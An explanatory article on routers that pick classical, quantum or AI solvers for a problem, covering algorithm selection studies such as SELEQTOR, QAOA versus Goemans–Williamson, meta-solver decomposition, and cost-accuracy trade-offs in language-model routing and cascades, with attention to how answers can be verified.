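# Automated choice between classical, quantum and AI solvers, and how their answers are checked

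## Solvers, routers and verifiers: the path from a question to a checked answer

Automated solver selection is the use of software to decide what kind of program or machine should work on a given problem. A *solver* is any system that takes a problem and returns an answer. For most of the history of computing, the available solvers were all conventional programs, but today they can include quantum processors and AI models. The program that decides which solver receives a problem is a *router*, and the person, program or machine that decides whether to accept the answer is a *verifier*. The wider choice of solvers has made it harder for the verifier to test a doubtful calculation in the obvious way, by repeating it. No conventional computer can repeat some quantum computations, and a second run of an AI model proves very little.

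### From question to answer

A question passes through five stages: formulation, choice of solver, computation, check and use. For example, a delivery company may want short routes for its vans. Poser, Eichhorn and Schaefer (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for Formulating Hybrid Quantum-Classical Meta-Solver Strategies*, built a small working router for this problem.

Formulation turns the company's question into something a solver accepts, here a graph with a node for each stop and a distance for each pair. Many quantum solvers need a further translation, into a string of yes-or-no variables and a cost formula to minimise. The formula can't directly enforce rules like "visit every customer once", so the modeller adds a penalty for breaking them. *Beyond QAOA* (Lau, 2026), a review of AI and quantum methods for optimisation, explains that the penalty must be large enough to deter violations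 but small enough not to swamp the real cost. If the penalty is badly chosen, the optimal solution to the formula can be a useless delivery plan. Rerunning the solver will never expose that mistake, so the verifier has to check the answer against the original question.

The router follows a few if-then rules. It sends problems with fewer than four nodes to a quantum solver and splits larger ones into separate round trips. Trips with more than five nodes go to a classical program named LKH-3, and the rest go to a quantum solver. Poser and colleagues tried the rules on a standard 19-node test case, which split into trips of 11, 8 and 2 nodes (the total exceeds 19 presumably because every trip includes the depot). Only the 2-node trip qualifies for a quantum solver. The thresholds reflect how little a simulated quantum processor can handle, and Poser and colleagues don't claim that quantum computing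 is better below them.

Every strategy in this language must end in a solver call, so that an answer always comes back, but the language does not require anyone to test that answer. A delivery plan is easy to test before the vans leave, by checking that it includes every customer and adding up the distances.

Scientific questions take more work at the start. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan from US Department of Energy laboratories, describes mapping a science problem onto a quantum computer as a "hand-crafted sequence of steps" that needs experts at many points. The stages can also form a loop. In the plan's materials example, a quantum computer simulates a small cluster of sites in a crystal, a classical computer approximates the surroundings, and results pass back and forth until they stop changing. This convergence checks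 only that the two calculations agree with each other.

### Three substrates

The *substrate* is the kind of machinery that does the computing. A classical computer stores bits, each 0 or 1, and changes them by explicit instructions. A programmer can stop it at any step and inspect the bits. A neural network, the machinery behind current AI models, runs on the same chips, but nobody wrote its rules. Instead, training adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the outputs suited the training examples. Anyone with those numbers can repeat the calculation, but inspecting them rarely explains why the model gave one answer rather than another.

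A quantum processor stores information in *qubits*. The state of *n* qubits assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2^*n* possible strings of *n* bits. *Gates*, operations on one or two qubits at a time, change the amplitudes, and a sequence of gates is a circuit. *Measurement* doesn't reveal the amplitudes directly. It returns a single string at random, with probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude, so Lau recommends thinking of a quantum optimiser as a programmable sampler. Estimating an average requires preparing and measuring the state many times, and the statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of repetitions, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs. *Noise* causes errors in gates, most often in two-qubit gates, and as circuits get deeper the output drifts towards uniformly random strings. Bennink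 and colleagues estimate that today's best machines can run about 5,000 operations on about 100 physical qubits. Error correction, which spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over dozens or hundreds of physical ones, should raise that limit.

### Recomputing and checking

Checking an answer means doing enough work to accept or reject it, which may take far less computation than recomputing it. For example, factoring 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes twenty-three attempts to reach 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the search becomes enormous, while the multiplication stays trivial. Where the answer alone does not allow such a shortcut, a solver can sometimes supply a *certificate*, extra data that makes the check quick.

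A good check has two properties. *Completeness* guarantees that the verifier accepts a correct answer with high probability, and *soundness* guarantees that it accepts a wrong answer only with small, stated probability. A verifier needs both, since it could be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything. Multiplying out the factors has completeness 1 and an error probability of 0. Other checks rely on random choices and can accept a wrong answer, but repeating them makes this less likely. If a wrong answer passes a test half the time, and every round uses fresh random choices, it passes twenty rounds with probability 1/2^20, about one in a million.

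Complexity theory gives a rough guide to which answers can be checked quickly. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those where a classical computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, given a suitable certificate, or short proof. BQP contains those that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error, which repetition reduces. Factoring, put as a yes-or-no question ("does this number have a factor between 2 and *k*?"), belongs to both NP and BQP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time classical method for it. It therefore suits a quantum computer whose answers must be checked by a classical one. But theorists suspect that BQP also contains problems outside NP, where a correct "yes"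 would have no certificate that a classical computer could check in polynomial time.

Complexity classes have limits as a guide to routing, because they describe the hardest inputs as size grows, while a router handles one input at a time. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), a perspective from Google's quantum group, warns that even for problems as hard as anything in BQP, the natural examples are often easy for classical computers on average.

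The form of the answer also affects what a verifier can do. The answer to a *decision* problem is yes or no, and a bare "yes" contains nothing a verifier can check. The answer to a *search* problem is an object, such as a factor, that meets a condition, and the verifier tests the condition.

The goal of *optimisation* is to find the best such object, so checking an answer means confirming both its score and that no other object scores higher. Suppose five roads join five towns in a ring, and each town is to be coloured red or blue so that as many roads as possible join different colours. This is a small case of MaxCut, a standard benchmark. If *z*ᵢ is +1 when town *i* is red and −1 when it is blue, the road between towns *i* and *j* contributes (1 − *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ)/2, which is 1 when the colours differ and 0 when they match. Alternating the colours as far as possible scores four, which can be confirmed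 by counting. A score of five is impossible because colours cannot alternate all the way round an odd ring. For a graph with thousands of nodes, there may be no proof that short that a score is the best possible.

In *estimation*, the solver must return a number within a tolerance, and "correct" has no meaning unless that tolerance is stated. In *sampling*, the solver must return random draws from a specified distribution. No single draw is right or wrong, so the verifier has to check the distribution from a limited number of draws.

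### Why recomputing fails

The most direct way to recompute a quantum circuit on a classical machine is to store every amplitude and update them gate by gate. In double precision a complex number takes 16 bytes, so *n* qubits need 16 × 2^*n* bytes. The lecture notes *Who can compete with quantum computers?* (2026) point out that running time grows only linearly with the number of gates, so long circuits on few qubits are manageable. Memory is what runs out:

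| Qubits | Memory for the full state |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 KiB |
| 30 | 16 GiB |
| 40 | 16 TiB |
| 50 | 16 PiB |

A well-equipped laptop can simulate 30 qubits, but 50 strain JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, because each added qubit doubles the memory needed. JUPITER has about 24,000 combined processor-and-graphics units, but the simulation program can use only a power of two of them, 16,384, according to *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026). Each unit has 128 GiB available for the quantum state, enough for 34 qubits at 8 bytes per amplitude. Using 16,384 (2^14) units adds 14 qubits, for a total of 48. Their combined 2 PiB is an eighth of what 50 qubits need in double precision (16 bytes per amplitude). *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) reached 50 qubits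 with a memory-saving technique. In double precision, 100 qubits would take about 2 × 10^31 bytes.

But a large qubit count does not by itself put an answer out of classical reach. Many circuits produce states in which distant parts of the register are only weakly entangled (roughly, almost independent), and classical methods such as tensor networks can represent those states with many small arrays instead of one huge one. Researchers may also solve the underlying problem with another method, without simulating the circuit. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (Menssen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM experiment on a magnetic model whose lattice nobody had studied before; several groups soon simulated it classically. A result described as "beyond classical recomputation" is therefore beyond only the classical methods known at the time.

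### Five answers and what a checker can do with them

The table applies these distinctions to five questions. The fourth refers to random circuit sampling, in which a quantum processor runs randomly chosen gates and returns the strings it measures.

| Question | Type | What a checker can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | Search | Multiply the factors | Nothing |
| Find a good cut of a graph | Optimisation | Count the edges that cross the cut | Whether a better cut exists |
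| Estimate a property of a material | Estimation | Repeat the estimate on another quantum computer, or measure the material | Errors common to both machines; whether the model fits the material |
| Sample from a random quantum circuit | Sampling | Simulate the circuit, at exponential cost | The samples themselves, once the circuit is too large to simulate |
| Judge a research proposal | A judgement with no agreed answer | Test the factual claims behind it, ask experts, or wait for results | Often the verdict itself: a rejected project may never produce results |

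The materials row covers much of what scientists want quantum computers for. Bennink and colleagues give the example of the Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons in a crystal that shows some of the behaviour of high-temperature superconductors. A cluster of four sites with eight surrounding sites is at the limit of classical methods. A six-by-six cluster might need 200 to 300 logical qubits and 100 million of the most resource-intensive logical operations, which is far beyond present hardware. Experiments on certain layered materials could validate the result. Menssen and colleagues note that for some molecules, comparison with a measured spectrum may be the only check available, and the measurement can itself be difficult.

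Babbush and colleagues argue that a result nobody can check in reasonable time is not useful, because if the quality of an answer makes any difference in the world, somebody can use that feedback to verify it. They allow exceptions, such as certified random numbers. The argument is persuasive for a new battery material, which either performs or does not. It is weaker where feedback comes late, because people act on the answer before it is checked, and for a research proposal the check may never happen.

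### Answers no machine can repeat and answers no person can follow

An answer can be hard to check because no classical machine can repeat the computation, or because no person can follow the steps that support the answer. If a future quantum computer factored a number too large for any classical method, only the first difficulty would apply, since a person could still follow the multiplication that confirms the result. An AI model's verdict on a research proposal has only the second. Anyone with the model and the right chips can run it again, but no person can trace the billions of multiplications between the proposal and the verdict, and the second run will reproduce any mistake in the first. Samples from large random quantum circuits have both difficulties.

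A verifier can get around the limits of classical machines with a certificate, a second quantum device or an experiment. But a person who cannot follow the reasoning needs either an explanation or a check simple enough to understand and trust without one, and faster hardware does not help with that.

### How far existing routers reach

Routers that choose among all three substrates are hard to find. Some work within one, such as the internet company Cloudflare's service that picks an AI model for each request (InfoQ, *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway*, 2026). Others, like the delivery router, span classical and quantum solvers. *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing* (2026) describes a larger example on real quantum hardware. Its software splits a protein and the molecule bound to it into fragments, then sends each fragment either to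 a classical chemistry method or to one that uses samples from a quantum processor, depending on the fragment's size and the accuracy required. Strangeworks' company page *The Compute Advantage* advertises routing across quantum, quantum-inspired, high-performance and classical machines, with no AI models among the solvers.

AI appears in several of these systems, usually to choose or operate the solver. Fujitsu (2022) announced AI-based software that selects between a supercomputer and a 39-qubit quantum simulator by time, accuracy and cost. The simulator itself runs on a classical machine, so both options are classical. *A Model Context Protocol Server for Quantum Execution in Hybrid Quantum-HPC Environments* (Shiraishi, 2026) connects a language model to quantum tools so that it can launch jobs from plain-language requests, but the model does not solve the problems itself.

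The *Quantum Advantage Evaluator*, a small web tool, comes closest to choosing between classical, quantum and AI solvers. A user describes a problem, and a language model writes an assessment of whether it suits a quantum computer, AI or conventional high-performance computing. The tool then directs the user to a suitable cloud workspace, where the user still has to run the problem and check the answer.

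## How a program chooses between classical and quantum solvers

The delivery router's designers set its thresholds by judgement. Their task was a case of the *algorithm selection problem*, which the computer scientist John Rice set out in 1976. The problem involves a collection of problem instances, a set of solvers and a measure to minimise, such as running time or distance from the best possible answer. Running every solver on every instance would identify the best one for each, but only after all of them had run. A router instead chooses a solver using *features*, which are properties of an instance that it can compute quickly, such as the number of stops on a delivery round. Let *f*(*x*) be the features of instance *x*, and *c*(*a*, *x*) the value of the measure when solver *a* runs on it. The task is to find the selection rule *S* that minimises the average of *c*(*S*(*f*(*x*)), *x*)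 over the instances the router will meet.

A router that rarely picks the wrong solver can still have a long average run time. Suppose half of all instances are small and half are large. Solver A takes 1 second on small instances and 1,000 seconds on large ones, while solver B takes 10 seconds on either. A router that sends every small instance to A, but also sends it one in ten large instances, picks the faster solver 95% of the time and averages 55 seconds per instance. Using B for everything picks the faster solver only half the time but averages 10 seconds.

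A router extracts the features, predicts how the solvers will perform, chooses one, and falls back on a default when the prediction is too uncertain. Extraction must use far fewer resources than solving, or it cancels the savings from choosing a better solver. The router can predict directly which solver is likely to do best, or it can estimate the resources each would use and choose the one with the lowest estimate. The fallback may be a fixed solver, like the compulsory "else" branch in the language that Poser and colleagues designed, or a person. The same scheme works for choosing between AI models, and the estimate can include the resources needed to check the answer.

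### A hand-written decision tree

The simplest predictor is an expert's rule of thumb. Yuri Alexeev presented one for quantum circuits in a 2024 talk, and Chundury, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SELEQTOR*, reproduce it:

1. If the circuit splits sensibly into smaller circuits, cut it up and put each piece through the steps below.
2. If it has fewer than 50 qubits, use a state-vector simulator, which stores every amplitude.
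3. Otherwise, if its depth (the number of successive layers of gates) is under 100, use a tensor-network simulator.
4. Otherwise, if most of its gates are Clifford gates, use a near-Clifford simulator.
5. Anything left is a "candidate for quantum advantage".

Clifford gates are a restricted set of quantum gates that can entangle many qubits, but a classical computer can track their effect with a compact table instead of a full list of amplitudes. The computation needed grows roughly as the cube of the number of qubits, so circuits made only of these gates are easy to simulate at almost any size.

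This tree is simple enough that its errors are easy to see. The 50-qubit threshold assumes access to one of the world's largest supercomputers. Because the tree checks the number of qubits before the type of gates, it sends a 40-qubit circuit made entirely of Clifford gates to a state-vector simulator that needs 16 TiB of memory, although the compact table would fit in a kilobyte. The depth rule ignores how the gates connect the qubits, which also determines how much computation a tensor-network simulator needs. It would send Google's 2019 random-circuit experiment, with 53 qubits and 20 cycles of gates, to such a simulator, although Google designed the circuit to be hard to simulate.

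The decision tree chooses the quantum computer only when three kinds of simulation look unpromising, which doesn't guarantee that a quantum processor can run the circuit. A circuit with 50 qubits and 100 layers can have as many as 5,000 gates, which is about the limit that Bennink and colleagues estimate for today's best machines.

### Learning from past runs

Chundury and colleagues, at North Carolina State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, replaced the fixed thresholds with a model trained on records of real runs. Their system, SELEQTOR, chooses a *backend*, the simulator or quantum processor that executes a circuit. The candidates included five simulators and IBM quantum processors. The training data came from eight families of benchmark circuits, and the simulators ran on part of the Frontier supercomputer.

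For each run, SELEQTOR records 35 measurements, from the number of computing nodes to the error rates of the device where these are available. The model uses 57 features. Many of them describe the circuit after compilation, because compilation adds gates. A quantum processor can usually apply two-qubit gates only between certain pairs of qubits, so the compiler has to insert extra gates to let distant qubits interact. Compilation made the circuits deeper by a median factor of 2.9, and by a factor of more than 30 in the worst cases, which a rule based only on the original circuit doesn't take into account.

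The training label for each workload was the backend with the lowest mean wall-clock time, the elapsed time from start to finish. A *random forest* then learned to predict this label by combining the votes of 300 decision trees, each built from a random part of the data and features. A second forest predicts how long the run will take, so that a supercomputer's scheduler can reserve the right amount of time. Its mean error was about 15 seconds on runs whose lengths spanned more than four orders of magnitude, so its predictions are good enough for booking long jobs but of little use for short ones.

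SELEQTOR picked the fastest backend for 95% of the workloads held back from training, compared with 65% for the hand-written tree and 55% for always using NWQ-Sim, a state-vector simulator. Chundury and colleagues held back a tenth of the data for this test but don't give the number of workloads. The three scores match 19, 13 and 11 out of 20, so the test probably covered 20 workloads or a multiple of 20. If it covered 20, a 95% confidence interval for SELEQTOR's accuracy runs from about 75% to almost 100%, and SELEQTOR was right on only six more workloads than the tree.

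The tree was also a weak baseline. Chundury and colleagues plot runtimes only for circuits of up to about 35 qubits, so the 50-qubit rule would send all of these circuits to a state-vector simulator. They did score the tree generously in one respect, counting its choice as correct whenever the fastest backend belonged to the family it selected.

SELEQTOR's choices ran 2.57 times faster than NWQ-Sim on average across all the test workloads. NWQ-Sim was already the fastest on 55% of them, where no gain was possible, so the gain on the rest must have averaged roughly 4.5 times.

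Runtime on quantum hardware rises slowly with the number of qubits, while the time for state-vector simulation doubles with each one. The hardware becomes faster near 25 qubits for GHZ circuits, which put all the qubits into a shared superposition of all zeros and all ones, and near 28 for circuits that simulate a simple magnet. However, a simulator based on matrix product states, a tensor-network method suited to weak entanglement, stayed faster than the hardware at every size tested. GHZ circuits also consist entirely of Clifford gates, so a classical computer can simulate them with hundreds of qubits. The crossover at 25 qubits happens because state-vector simulation becomes slow, so it is not evidence of quantum advantage.

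To test how well the model generalises, Chundury and colleagues removed one backend at a time from the training data. Accuracy fell by 0.18 on average, and by 0.50, to 0.45, when they removed NWQ-Sim. A classifier can't choose a backend that wasn't in its training data, so without NWQ-Sim it must fail on the 55% of workloads where NWQ-Sim is fastest, and 0.45 is the highest accuracy it can reach. For the same reason, SELEQTOR can't recommend a newly installed quantum processor until somebody has collected runs on it and retrained the model. Retraining takes seconds, but time on quantum hardware is expensive and often involves a queue.

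Chundury and colleagues use "best" to mean fastest, so a noisy processor that returns nearly random strings in a second would be labeled better than a simulator that returns accurate samples in a minute. They leave fidelity and price to future work, and point out that the same training method would work with a different definition of "best".

SELEQTOR also chooses only among ways to run a quantum circuit, so someone must first turn the problem into one. Given a circuit for planning delivery routes, it can choose between simulating the circuit and running it on quantum hardware, but LKH-3, a classical routing program that would probably do better than either, is not among its options.

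### What orchestration software automates

Routers like SELEQTOR connect to *orchestration software*, which passes jobs between classical and quantum machines and collects the results. The chipmaker NVIDIA's CUDA-Q, a widely used example, lets developers write one program that runs across ordinary processors, graphics chips and a quantum processor, though the developer still decides which part runs where. Other companies connect their machines and services to CUDA-Q. For example, the cloud provider Scaleway runs CUDA-Q programs on hardware from Alpine Quantum Technologies, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA-Q Accelerates Quantum Workloads at GTC 2026* (2026).

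In September 2026 NVIDIA added a layer named CUDA-Q Logical to its CUDA-Q platform. *Nvidia expands CUDA-Q platform to support fault-tolerant quantum processors* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the number of physical qubits a program needs on an error-corrected machine depends on the choice of error-correcting code. To help with this choice, the layer lets developers model different algorithms, codes and processor designs side by side and pick a good combination before they set up any hardware. *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the physics laboratory Fermilab finished design work in three weeks that would have taken five months. Another early user, the start-up Iceberg Quantum, estimated that 1,000 logical qubits would require 150,000 physical ones.

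CUDA-Q Logical speeds up the comparison of designs for a quantum computer, which starts after somebody has decided to use one. *NVIDIA Adds Orchestration Layer to Quantum Computing Platform* (Ankerholz, 2026) describes this as orchestration and quotes NVIDIA on switching between these options to find the best configuration. CUDA-Q Logical could still be useful to a router that chooses between classical and quantum solvers, because it estimates a future machine's requirements without data from past runs. The router would also need an equally good estimate for the best classical method.

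### Whether to use a quantum solver at all

Most research on whether a problem suits a quantum solver in the first place has been in optimisation. In *To quantum or not to quantum*, Moussa, Calandra and Dunjko (2020) applied algorithm selection to quantum optimisation by comparing two methods for MaxCut, the problem of colouring a graph's nodes with two colours so that as many edges as possible join nodes of different colours.

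The quantum method was the quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA). It begins with an equal superposition of all possible colourings. One operation then shifts the phase of each colouring's amplitude according to its score, and another mixes the amplitudes of colourings that differ at a single node. Repeating both operations *p* times, with well-chosen settings, makes a measurement more likely to return a good colouring. A classical program has to find the 2*p* settings.

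The classical method was the Goemans–Williamson algorithm. It replaces each node's colour with an arrow in a high-dimensional space, which turns the problem into one that a computer can solve efficiently. It then divides the space with a random plane and colours each node according to which side its arrow is on. For any graph, the resulting cut has on average at least 0.878 times as many edges as the best possible cut.

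Moussa and colleagues generated 280 random graphs, 20 at each size from 11 to 24 nodes, with every node joined to four others. They simulated QAOA without noise on a classical computer. At *p* = 10, QAOA's average cut was larger than Goemans–Williamson's on 92% of the graphs. The margin was small, with a median ratio to the best cut of 0.980 for QAOA and 0.966 for Goemans–Williamson.

They then trained classifiers to answer two questions about each graph without running QAOA. One was whether QAOA would do better than the classical method. Since it usually did, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 92% of the time, so Moussa and colleagues used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on this measure, and their classifier scored over 96%. It needed only two features from the output of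 Goemans–Williamson: how close the average cut came to a theoretical ceiling, and how much the cuts varied. The router therefore has to run the classical method first, then decide whether QAOA is worth running as well.

In the harder task, the classifier predicted whether QAOA would exceed 98% of the best possible cut and also beat Goemans–Williamson by at least two percentage points. Only 24 graphs met this standard. The classifier's balanced accuracy was about 82%, but the published figures correspond to finding 19 of the 24 graphs and wrongly flagging 37 others, so about two in three of the flagged graphs did not meet the standard.

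Both scores are probably somewhat too high. Moussa and colleagues tried several kinds of model, with simple ones scoring below 63%, then used an automated search to look for the model that scored best on the same 280 graphs, with no separate set for a final test. The results also don't show that QAOA is a good way to solve these problems. They chose Goemans–Williamson for the comparison partly because ordinary classical heuristics find the best cut so easily at these sizes that there would have been nothing to compare.

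Volpe, Quetschlich and colleagues (2024), in *A Predictive Approach for Selecting the Best Quantum Solver*, widened the choice to five solvers, using more than 500 problems. All the problems were in QUBO form (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation), the usual translation into yes-or-no variables and a formula to minimise. Four of the solvers were quantum. Three of these, QAOA and two other circuit-based methods, ran on a simulator, and the fourth was a quantum annealer, a special-purpose machine made by D-Wave. The fifth solver was simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes to a solution and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse.

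Volpe and colleagues ran each solver 100 times per problem and combined several measures, such as how often it found the best answer and how far off it was on average, into one score. A random forest with nine features, all simple statistics of the objective function, then picked the top solver in 73% of cases and one of the top two in 91%. Always choosing QAOA would have picked the top solver in a little under half of cases. On average, the chosen solver's probability of finding the best answer was only about two percentage points below the top solver's.

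The classifier's design, though, biases it towards quantum solvers, even for problems that may not need them. When solvers tied, Volpe and colleagues chose a quantum one as the label and ranked simulated annealing last, so simulated annealing was chosen only when it was strictly better, on about a tenth of the problems. They also ignored running time, because simulating a quantum circuit is so slow that the comparison would have been unfair to the quantum methods. Both decisions are reasonable for a tool meant to help people explore quantum optimisation, but a company that wants the cheapest adequate answer would need the opposite rule for ties.

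### Splitting a problem before choosing

A quantum processor may suit one part of a problem but be far too small for the rest, so choosing one solver for the whole problem is often too crude. *Hybrid Meta-Solving for Practical Quantum Computing* (Eichhorn, Schweikart et al., 2024) describes a way to choose solvers part by part. An expert draws up a tree of possible decompositions for a type of problem, and each path from the original problem to a final solver is a complete method. For delivery routes, one branch gives the whole problem to LKH-3, while others divide the stops into clusters and pass each cluster to LKH-3, QAOA or a quantum annealer.

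Eichhorn and colleagues thought fully automatic selection was too difficult, so they planned software that suggests a route through the tree and lets the user decide. When no rule of thumb favours one route, the software would run several in parallel and let the user compare the results. This multiplies the computation required but removes the need to predict which route will do best, and it works well where answers are easy to compare, as with delivery plans. The 2024 prototype didn't yet include the suggestions or the full parallel scheme. Poser and colleagues later built a rule language on the same toolbox that makes the choice automatically, using conditions an expert has written in advance.

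Splitting a problem can make the solution worse, as a test on 23 delivery problems showed. LKH-3 on its own produced nearly optimal plans within seconds. Clustering the stops first made LKH-3 faster but its plans worse, because a good plan may need a route that crosses between clusters. Eichhorn and colleagues simulated QAOA on the clusters using a laptop, but it solved only two of the 23 problems because most clusters were still too large for it. A router that compares solvers only on the individual parts would not account for the quality lost by splitting.

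### Where the training labels run out

A learned router needs training examples labelled with the right solver. Someone has to run the solvers to produce those labels, which limits the range of problems the router can learn from.

| Router | What the label records | What it took to produce | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chundury and colleagues | Fastest backend | Finished runs on the backends | About 35 qubits for state-vector simulation |
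| Moussa and colleagues, simpler question | Method with the better average cut | Runs of both methods, with QAOA simulated | 24 nodes |
| Moussa and colleagues, harder question | Whether QAOA comes close to the best cut and clearly wins | The same runs, plus a search through all possible cuts | 24 nodes |
| Volpe and colleagues | Solver with the best score | 100 runs of each solver, plus a reference answer | The largest circuits their simulators could handle |

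The training examples stop roughly where classical computers can no longer solve the problem, which is also where a quantum computer might start to be worth its price. Beyond that point the router has to extrapolate, and random forests do this badly. Each tree sorts an instance into a group of training examples and returns that group's answer, so the forest cannot continue a trend. It treats a 100-qubit circuit much like the largest circuits in its training data.

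A label that records only speed can still be assigned when a simulation runs out of time, because the timeout shows that the simulator is slower than the limit. Chundury and colleagues' plots have gaps where jobs exceeded their time limit. A router could learn from such failures to prefer quantum hardware, but nobody would have confirmed that the hardware's output was right.

Labels based on quality can also cover problems too large to simulate classically, if the answers are easy to score. For example, a researcher can run QAOA on a real quantum processor, run a classical method on the same large graph, and count the edges in each cut to see which is better, without knowing the best possible cut. This doesn't work for estimates of a material's properties, because when two solvers return different numbers, the researcher can't tell from the numbers alone which is closer to the truth. A router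 can therefore learn to choose solvers for quality only on problems where someone can judge the answers.

### What theory can tell a router

Theorems don't depend on training data, so they can guide a router at problem sizes that nobody has tested. Some theorems also limit routing itself. Moussa and colleagues argue that no efficient program is likely to predict perfectly how well even the Goemans–Williamson algorithm will do.

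Suppose a program could always tell whether the algorithm's cut reaches 94% of the best possible size. If the cut does, its size underestimates the optimum by at most 6%. If it doesn't, the program can divide the cut's size by 0.94 to get a larger estimate that is still below the optimum. Because the algorithm guarantees 0.878 of the optimum on average, this larger estimate is at least 0.878/0.94, or about 93%, of the true value. The program would therefore estimate the optimum to within about 7%, while the algorithm alone guarantees only about 12%. Under the unique games conjecture, an assumption about how hard such problems are to approximate, improving on the 0.878 guarantee for every graph is as hard as solving any problem in NP. If the conjecture holds, more training data alone would not eliminate a learned router's mistakes, although the router may still do well on the graphs that users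 actually have.

A November 2026 paper by David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence settles the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the kinds of problem on which a quantum computer can gain enormously. The conjecture dates from a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model, and that the proof-checking program Lean verified the main theorem.

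The theorem counts how many times an algorithm reads its input. Each read is called a *query*. Swayne compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1. A classical query opens one box, while a quantum query can act on a superposition of boxes. The quantum query doesn't reveal all their contents, but interference between the possibilities can bring out a pattern across the whole row.

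According to the theorem, a classical algorithm can approximate any quantum algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question with *T* queries, estimating its probability of answering "yes" on all but a small fraction of randomly chosen inputs. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed fraction of exceptions, the number of classical queries grows only as a fixed power of *T*, so an exponential saving in queries is impossible on most random inputs.

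The theorem leaves out a small fraction of inputs, and exponential gains on yes-or-no questions remain possible for those with special structure. For example, Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring, works by finding the period of a repeating function. Hardly any random rows of boxes repeat in this way, so the rows that do can all fall within that small fraction.

This supports having a router assume by default that a quantum solver won't give an exponential gain on a yes-or-no question about data with no known structure. A fixed-power gain can still be large in practice. For example, if the classical query count were the fourth power of the quantum count (an invented figure), 100 quantum queries could correspond to 100 million classical ones. The theorem also applies only to the number of times the input is read, not to total computing time, and it doesn't cover search or sampling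 problems.

Detecting structure would be the hardest part for a router. It can count nodes, gates and layers, but there may be patterns that no quick test can detect, just as well-encrypted text looks random without the key. People usually know that a problem has structure because they know where it came from, for example that a function repeats because it arose from factoring. Whoever formulates the problem can pass that knowledge to the router as a feature, but a router given only the finished circuit or cost formula may be unable to recover it.

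## How AI models are selected, and how they select solvers

A query to an AI model is ordinary text, which gives a router less information than a circuit or a graph does. Length is a poor guide to difficulty, since a one-line question about prime numbers can be much harder than a long request to tidy up an email. But the possible savings are large, as *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the fees for popular language models could differ by a factor of a hundred.

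### Choosing before or after the answer

A *predictive router* chooses a model based only on the query. RouteLLM (2024), an early example, chose between a strong model and a cheap one. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteLLM as trained on preference data, a record of which of two answers people liked better.

A router of this kind sends a query to the strong model when the predicted benefit passes a threshold. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, give each model the score (1 − λ)*p* − λ*c*, where *p* is its estimated chance of answering correctly, *c* is its normalised cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. The strong model has the higher score when

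*p*(strong) − *p*(cheap) > λ/(1 − λ) × (*c*(strong) − *c*(cheap)).

If the strong model costs 1, the cheap one costs 0.05 and λ is 0.2, the threshold is about 0.24. A query with estimated chances of 90% and 60% goes to the strong model, while one with 95% and 80% goes to the cheap model.

A *cascade* sends each query to a cheap model first. A *scorer* rates the answer, and the system returns it if the rating is high enough or otherwise passes the query to a stronger model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that FrugalGPT's scorer was a small language model trained to estimate the quality of answers, and that an optimiser chose the order of the models and the threshold at each stage. Some later cascades need no trained scorer. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes AutoMix, in which the model checks its own answer, and another cascade that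 passes the query to a stronger model when several answers disagree.

The cascade has better evidence than the predictive router because it examines an actual answer. But every escalated query incurs two fees, and the user waits for both models.

### A cascade in numbers

The cost of a cascade has three parts, which *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) sets out: the cheap model's fee, the cost of deciding whether to accept its answer, and the strong model's fee whenever the answer is rejected. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per query and gets 20% of queries wrong, the strong model costs 20, and the scorer costs almost nothing. The scorer passes 70% of the cheap model's answers, including a quarter of the wrong ones. For 100 queries, this gives:

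| Cheap model's answer | Scorer passes | Scorer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Each of the 100 queries costs 1, and 30 of them cost another 20, so the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7. If the strong model gets 10% of those 30 queries wrong, it adds 3 wrong answers to the 5 that the scorer passed, for a total error rate of 8%.

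The cheap model alone would cost 1 and get 20% of the queries wrong. The strong model alone would cost 20. The cascade is more accurate than the strong model alone only if the strong model would get more than 5 wrong among the 70 queries that the cascade does not send to it.

Even with a perfect strong model, the 5 wrong answers that the scorer passed would remain, and only a better scorer could reduce the error further. The scorer also rejects 15 correct answers, and answering those queries again uses 300 of the 700 units. It accepts 81% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones. Repeating the check would not help, because a trained scorer normally gives the same answer the same rating.

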